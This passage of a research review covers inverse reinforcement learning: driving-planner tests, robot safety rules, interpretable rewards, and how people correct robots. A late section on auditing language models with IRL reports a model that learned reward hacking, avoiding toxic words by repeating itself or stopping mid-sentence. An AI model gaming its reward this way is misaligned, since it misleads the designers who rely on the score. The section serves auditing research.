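TreeIRL keeps the scorer but replaces the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, the type of search that AlphaZero uses. It controls only the car's speed along its lane. For each half-second of the next 8 seconds, the search selects one of five levels of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so there are 5¹⁶ (about 150 billion) possible sequences. The search runs for 400 rounds, concentrating on initial choices that have worked well so far, and uses a simple formula for following the car in front to estimate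 how each would continue. It then passes 100 trajectories from the most frequently visited branches to the scorer.

The system therefore uses two rewards. To find candidates that avoid collisions, keep a reasonable distance and make progress, the search uses a reward that engineers wrote by hand. The system then uses the learned reward to choose the most human-like candidate. Tomov and colleagues describe this as leaving safety mainly to the search and comfort mainly to IRL.

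However, the search penalizes collisions heavily instead of ruling them out, so dangerous candidates are unlikely but still possible among the 100. The search also assumes that other road users will follow their predicted paths whatever the car does, so it doesn't distinguish a driver who would slow down to let the car in from one who wouldn't.

The car has to make a new plan at least ten times a second. A version of the search that used a neural network to simulate each future took 912 milliseconds per plan on a laptop, while the version with the simple formula took 10 milliseconds.

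### Tests in simulation and on public roads

Tomov and colleagues first compared seven planners in 7,051 short simulations based on recorded traffic in Las Vegas. A planner trained by imitation alone caused a collision in 5% of the simulations, compared with 1% each for TreeIRL, both versions of DriveIRL and the tree search without a learned reward.

To tell these four apart, they looked at 134 simulations in which another vehicle suddenly cut in front of the car. TreeIRL collided in 19% of them and the search alone in 31%. DriveIRL collided in 34% without its safety filter and 16% with it. With the filter, DriveIRL collided slightly less often than TreeIRL but gave a rougher ride, staying within the limits for comfortable driving in 75% of these simulations, compared with 87% for TreeIRL. In both sets of simulations, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and did not react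 to the car.

The researchers then tested the four planners on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver ready to take over. The number of takeovers in the table is calculated from the distance driven and the reported rate.

| | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
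| Miles per takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
| Miles per report of discomfort | 1.40 | 1.74 | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| Miles per report of driving too slowly | none reported | 5.85 | 2.84 | 134.2 |

TreeIRL drove 12.5 times as far between takeovers as DriveIRL did without its filter. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as close to two orders of magnitude safer, but that applies only to keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front. DriveIRL failed to do this about once every 2.57 miles, and TreeIRL didn't fail at all. Four of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers were to prevent traffic-light violations.

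TreeIRL and the search alone use the same search, so comparing them shows what the learned reward contributed. Adding it more than doubled the distance between takeovers, from 7.68 to 17.89 miles, and raised the distance between reports of jerky driving from 2.83 to 13.42 miles. The size of the safety gain is uncertain because each system had only 15 takeovers. If takeovers happen independently of one another, the true ratio of the distances between takeovers could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.8.

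In an earlier test, DriveIRL with its filter drove 6.9 miles without a takeover. A drive that short can be misleading, because at the takeover rate measured later, about 36% of drives of that length would have no takeovers.

A takeover also depends partly on the safety driver's judgement. When the researchers simulated what would have happened without the driver, many of the takeovers turned out to be unnecessary. They argue that a takeover is still a useful measure because it reflects whether the people in the car felt safe.

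The comfort results were less consistent. The test team reported mild but uncomfortable braking about once every 3.22 miles with DriveIRL and once every 12.78 miles with TreeIRL. Software that detected such braking from the car's movements showed the opposite, with one event in 64.3 miles for DriveIRL and one every 15.79 miles for TreeIRL. For harsh braking, TreeIRL did better on both measures.

Even 17.89 miles between takeovers is far too few for a car without a safety driver, and the test didn't include decisions about changing lanes. But the test does show that a reward learned from people can improve a car's behaviour in real traffic when another part of the system limits its choices.

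### How this differs from working with one partner

The robot that carried a clothes hanger with a person, described earlier, is a useful comparison because it learned from the partner it was helping.

| | Google Maps | DriveIRL and TreeIRL | Clothes-hanger robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences it learned | Travellers in each region | Expert drivers | One partner's |
| Does it learn during use? | No | No | Yes, after each move |
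| What comes between the learned reward and the result | Route search and the traveller's own decision | Choice of candidates, smoothing of the movement and a safety driver | The robot's own planning and the person's grip |
| Adversarial training | No | No | No |

Learning from many people in advance avoids several of the problems of learning from a partner. The algorithm has plenty of data, engineers can test the reward before anyone depends on it, and people have little reason to change their behavior to teach the system. We can therefore infer little from the success of Google Maps and TreeIRL about whether a robot can safely revise its estimate of what someone wants while working beside them.

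These cases also don't provide evidence for adversarial IRL. Barnes and colleagues avoided it partly because adversarial training can be unstable and partly because it would have required a policy that worked for every destination. Tomov and colleagues compare their generator and scorer to the two networks in adversarial training, but their generator never learns from the scorer. Both systems used a form of maximum-entropy IRL with known or predicted movement, so neither needed the millions of practice steps that AIRL takes.

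A traveller can ignore a bad route, and the safety driver can brake, but someone working next to a robot arm may not have time to react to a mistake. The arm therefore needs limits that work without that person's intervention.

### Rules for robots that share a workspace

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers such limits. Its 2025 revision added requirements for robots that share a space with people, which were previously in a separate technical specification. A robot can slow down or stop as someone approaches, or limit the force and pressure of any contact. These limits apply however the robot's software chose the movement, so a robot that has inferred that its partner is in a hurry still may not exceed them.

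The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from January 2027, deals with learning more directly by setting requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

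The regulation also requires these machines to respond to people appropriately and, where relevant, to communicate what they are about to do. If software makes safety-related decisions, the machine must be able to record data about them, and the data must remain available for a year.

The regulation requires an independent body, not just the manufacturer, to assess a self-evolving system that uses machine learning and performs a safety function. A robot that learned how its partner likes to be handed a cup, and had a fixed and separate system to stop the arm, would probably not need this assessment because of its learning, but a robot that kept revising its minimum distance from the person's face probably would. The rule is less clear for a limit that the robot learned from demonstrations before it was sold and that never changes afterwards, because the regulation doesn't precisely define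 "self-evolving".

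## Can people see and correct what the agent has inferred?

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires that people be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times. A person can stop a robot arm without knowing why it moved, but correcting what the robot has learned is harder. Seeing the inferred reward, understanding a decision and changing the reward are separate abilities.

Suppose the cup robot passes close to someone's face. An engineer who can see the reward might find that closeness has a weight of only 0.1, but that may not explain the movement, because a chair might have blocked the detour. A person who pushes the arm away can change the robot's reward without seeing its weights.

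### Is a reward easier to read than a policy?

Researchers often claim that a reward is easier for people to understand than a policy, which is reasonable when the reward has a few named weights. The onion sorter's policy contains 480 independent probabilities, while the reward with six yes-or-no features has six weights. Anyone can check whether the weight on letting a bad onion through is negative.

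Even two weights can mislead a reader, though, because the cup recordings support only the difference between them. One pair that fits the recordings, (−0.69, 0.69), seems to describe a person who enjoys waiting, but the recordings don't establish that.

The claim is weaker for a neural network. An engineer can only check the scores it gives to particular situations, and reward shaping can change those scores without changing behaviour. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a cup and nothing for anything else. Reward shaping could subtract 50 points for moving to a side table and add 50 for leaving it. Going through the table would still earn 10 points (−50 + 50 + 10), the same as going straight to the person. But an engineer who looked up the score for the table would conclude that the robot strongly avoids it.

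Comparing the total reward of two complete paths with the same start and end is safer, because the shaping then cancels out.

### Rewards written as trees and programs

One way to keep a reward readable is to restrict its form, for example to a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a score. For the cup robot, the first question might be whether the cup is within 30 centimetres of the face. If so, the score is −2. If not, the next question might be whether the arm is moving faster than half a metre per second.

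*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) learns reward trees from preferences between pairs of behaviours. The method found compact rewards that matched the intended goal in four environments, and reading the trees helped the researchers debug them. But when it learned from a fixed set of recordings, a tree could pick up a feature that merely coincided with what mattered, an error called causal confusion. When it learned during the agent's training, it could settle on a reward too early.

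These trees need an engineer to supply the features. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) examines trees that train like neural networks and work directly on images, so they don't need hand-made features. But a question about a pattern of pixels is harder to understand than one about distance from a face.

A reward can also be a short program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write reward functions as code, keeps the versions that best explain expert demonstrations, and improves them over many rounds. The resulting code gave accurate rewards and strong policies on simulated robots, a grid world with language instructions, and tasks on Android phones. An engineer can run the code on a test case or correct a single line. The benchmarks measure whether the code produces good behaviour, but they don't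 test whether someone reading it would notice a mistake.

### Showing the reward through examples

People who don't read code can learn a robot's reward by watching it, which amounts to doing IRL in their heads. The robot then has to choose informative examples. Cup robots with the weights (0, 1.39) and (1, 2.39) act alike when the detour takes 2 seconds but differently when it takes 5, so showing the longer detour reveals much more. So does describing what the robot would do in a counterfactual, a version of the situation with something changed, such as the position of the furniture.

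A robot can also make its intentions visible as it moves. McPherson's doctoral thesis, *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety* (2022), treats each movement as evidence of the robot's intentions for the person watching. A path may avoid a collision and still come alarmingly close, so the method chooses one that shows early that the robot has taken the person into account. In one calculated example with two destinations, an ordinary path took three times as long as the method's path to show which destination the robot was heading for.

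People teaching a robot also need to know what it has learned so far. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, conference paper, May 2027) studies a robot with several teachers. Each teacher shows it pairs of table arrangements, one better than the other. If the robot picks its own questions, each answer rules out, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities. A teacher who knows the goal can rule out more, but wastes effort if someone else has already taught the same thing.

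To prevent this, the robot shows the teacher a pair of arrangements that reflects what it has learned. A simple version summarises the robot's average belief. Another version estimates what this teacher thinks the robot has learned and picks the pair that corrects the most errors in that view. For example, the robot may have learned that the cup belongs to the right of the plate without the teacher realising it. Once the robot shows this, the teacher can go on to teach that the cup also belongs further back.

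Mirenzi and Admoni tested both versions with 101 people, who took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final reward was closer to the true one with personalised statements than with no statements (p = 0.006) or simple ones (p = 0.018). The effects were small. If the differences between conditions follow a bell curve, about 62% of participants did better with personalised statements than with none. When the researchers counted only the improvement from participants' own lessons, personalised statements were still better than none, but not significantly better than simple ones.

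### When the person is missing something

Sometimes the robot is right and the person is wrong. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, built a robot that compares its own reward with the one its partner seems to be using. It assumes that the partner chooses sensibly but doesn't know about part of the reward. It then does the following:

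1. List every version of the reward with some parts missing, and compute how someone with each version would act.
2. Find the version that best explains what the partner has done.
3. Predict where that version would lead the partner.
4. Add each missing part in turn, and tell the partner about the one that would improve the result most.

In a simple grid, for instance, one corner is worth 10 points and another 100. If the partner walks towards the 10-point corner, the robot infers that they don't know about the 100-point one and tells them about it.

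The researchers tested the robot with 26 people in a colour version of Sudoku. Each person filled half the board with coloured blocks while the robot arm filled the other half. When someone picked up a block that would make the game impossible to finish, the robot interrupted. Ten people heard only that the move would lead to failure, while another ten also heard which rule it would eventually break. The remaining six never picked up such a block.

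Eight of the ten people who heard only the warning made the game unsolvable, compared with two of the ten who heard the reason. If reasons made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. Tabrez and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be confirmed in another experiment. In the survey, people who received bare warnings said they hadn't believed them because the move looked valid. Of the two who failed despite hearing a reason, one was too absorbed to listen and the other had started to treat the robot as a competitor.

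People also rated the robot as more helpful when it gave reasons than when it only gave warnings (p < 0.009), but they did not rate it as significantly more intelligent.

The method needs a policy for every combination of missing parts, so a reward with ten parts requires 1,024 policies. It also can't detect when a person believes in a rule that doesn't exist. Most importantly, the robot must already have the correct reward. The robot in the game had it because the researchers had trained it on every solution. A robot that has inferred its reward from demonstrations may have inferred the wrong one, and would then need correcting itself.

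### Correcting the robot by hand

A push is a quick way to do that. The robot compares the path it had planned with the path after the push, and changes its weights to favour the second:

new weights = old weights + step size × (features after the push − features before)

Suppose the cup robot planned a path that takes 1 second, with a closeness to the face of 1. Someone pushes the arm outwards, and the new path takes 1.5 seconds with a closeness of 0.4. The robot penalizes both time and closeness, so with a step size of 1, the penalty weight on closeness rises by 0.6 and the weight on time falls by 0.5.

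The person wanted the first change, but the second is a side effect, since they may be in just as much of a hurry as before. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by changing only one feature for each push, which here would be closeness. Bobu and colleagues' method, described earlier, also reduced unintended learning by making smaller changes when the robot's features couldn't explain the push well. But both methods still rely on a guess about what the person meant.

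### Asking what the person had in mind

Three systems from 2026 ask people for more information instead. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a common problem in demonstrations. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may forget to keep it away from a laptop, and the robot can't tell whether they forgot about the laptop or don't care about it.

The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If people are paying attention to the laptop, distance to the laptop should be similar across demonstrations. If it varies more than it would in simulated demonstrations that take the laptop into account, the robot says "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations. It then runs maximum-entropy IRL with a separate rationality parameter β for each feature. For the laptop, β is low in the old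 demonstrations and high in the new ones, and the reverse is true for the other features.

Twelve people guided a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed what it would currently do, or named the feature. The researchers scored the learned rewards on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward among the test paths. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021 on average, while scores fell by 0.018 with no comment and by 0.016 after the robot showed its behaviour. People who saw that behaviour often misidentified the problem.

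Most of the gain came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted them all equally, the score fell by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But this weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to concentrate on. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it. The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test how well it finds the problem in real people's demonstrations.

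Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ask about safety before preference. A person first drives a simulated racing car inside a learned simulator, where mistakes cost nothing. They then watch pairs of short clips and say whether each one is safe. If both are, they also say which they prefer. The answers determine the probability that the reward model should give to the first clip being better:

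| Answer | Target probability |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are safe and equally good, or both are unsafe | 0.5 |

The model uses the Boltzmann formula to turn the difference between the clips' total rewards into a probability. A target of 0.75 requires a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps widening the reward gap between safe and unsafe clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this priority for safety as a theorem, but the proof shows only that safety answers influence training more strongly, not that the car will be safe.

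After 500 answers, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than two versions trained on preferences alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.02). It also slowed down for bends and scored significantly less than one of those versions (p = 0.006). Each answer took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 and 7.4 seconds without the safety questions. One person gave most of the answers. A second person disagreed with about 2% of the safety-critical ones, and the car trained on the second person's answers stayed off the grass entirely.

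The method depends on those answers being right. The car still performed fairly well when the researchers corrupted up to 10% of the safety-critical answers, but not when they corrupted more than 15%. In a harder version with potholes and other cars, giving safety reasons more weight than other reasons made the car crash into other cars less often, but it hit more potholes and spent more time on the grass.

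In the third system, people choose the better of two robot paths and tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to predict both the choice and the reasons. The reasons affect the reward indirectly, through the part of the network that both predictions share.

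The researchers collected 350 comparisons and tested the resulting policies in simulated off-road driving. They also tried a penalty that keeps the learned reward small and smooth, which requires no extra answers from people. Three people then compared the paths without knowing which method produced them. The table shows results for the higher of two weights on the learned reward.

| Training | Reached the goal safely | Share of comparisons won |
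|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and smoothing | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to preferences made the paths much more popular, but smoothing did better on both measures. With the lower weight, smoothing was again slightly better than reasons. However, adding reasons to smoothing increased the distance from obstacles at both weights.

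The predicted reasons may also fail to explain the robot's behaviour. The network computes them separately from the reward, so it could score a path highly because the path is short and still label it "safe clearance".

### Recovering the objective of a language model

In the methods so far, the demonstrator is usually a person. Researchers have also used IRL to study trained language models, whose developers may not know exactly what training has taught them to pursue. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested the idea on models whose objective they had chosen themselves:

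1. Take a program that scores how toxic a text is, and use it as the true reward.
2. Train a language model with reinforcement learning to write less toxic text.
3. Collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original.
4. Find a reward that scores the trained model's replies higher, with a double penalty for getting a pair the wrong way round.
5. Compare this reward with the true one.

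The recovered reward correctly classified 84.2% of texts as toxic or non-toxic for a 70-million-parameter model and 88.5% for a 410-million-parameter model. Measured against the human labels, it was slightly more accurate than the true reward. Training new models on the recovered reward reduced toxicity about as much as training them on the true reward, or more.

These figures show how well the reward detects toxic text, not how well it predicts what the model will write. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing prediction in *The Alignment Auditor*. For models trained to be helpful, they measured how often the recovered reward scored the trained model's reply higher than the original model's. It did so for 72.5% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% for guessing. The reward was therefore wrong about more than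 a quarter of pairs, even though the auditors knew what kind of objective to look for.

Bou and colleagues use Bayesian IRL to show how uncertain the reward is. They divide the pairs into five rounds and update the probabilities after each one. When they used the reward from the first round to train a model to be less toxic, the model learned reward hacking, scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. It avoided toxic words by repeating itself, leaving the topic or stopping mid-sentence. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward and produced fluent text.

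This is useful evidence that training on a recovered reward can expose errors that don't show up in accuracy figures. The uncertainty estimates are less convincing. Bou and colleagues treat a narrower range of plausible rewards as a sign that the ambiguity is shrinking, but their approximation treats each weight as independent. In the cup example, the ambiguity lay along a line on which both weights rise together. The approximation can't represent such a line, so it can produce a narrow range even when many different rewards still fit. In one comparison, updating in rounds made the range much narrower, although accuracy stayed similar.

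Uncertainty was also higher for texts unlike the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Part of this correlation comes from the calculation itself, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of its features.

Other groups have tried to improve the recovered reward. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on pairs that the reward gets wrong or can barely separate, and reports better results than earlier IRL methods on models trained to avoid toxicity. *IR$^3$* (2026) recovers a reward as a separate network, then searches it for features linked to reward hacking so that engineers can repair them. It also notes that auditors have rarely used IRL on finished language models.

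The tests by Joselowitz, Bou and their colleagues used small models, short replies and a single known objective. An auditor of a large commercial model would have no true reward to compare with the inferred one, and the model's behaviour may reflect several objectives. The method also needs replies from an earlier version of the model, which outside auditors may not have.

### Do explanations make people safer?

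Tabrez and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence here that explanations can prevent mistakes, although the mistake would have left a game unfinished rather than injured someone. The force feedback described earlier, which let people feel what a robot was trying to do, also improved safety in a user study.

Other studies show that trust is a poor measure of whether a method works. Merker and colleagues' explanations improved the reward, but most participants preferred another method. The supervised robots in McPherson and colleagues' earlier study caused fewer false alarms but did not significantly increase trust.

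The larger danger is that people will trust an explanation of a wrong inference. The experiments by Tabrez, Merker and Mirenzi and their colleagues can't show how likely this is, because their robots always gave accurate information. Suppose people follow 20% of unexplained warnings and 80% of explained ones, whether or not the warnings are right. If 90 of 100 warnings are right, explanations lead people to follow 54 more correct warnings and 6 more wrong ones. If only 30 are right, explanations lead people to follow 18 more correct warnings and 42 more wrong ones. In the second case, explanations would improve safety only if they helped people notice when the robot is wrong.
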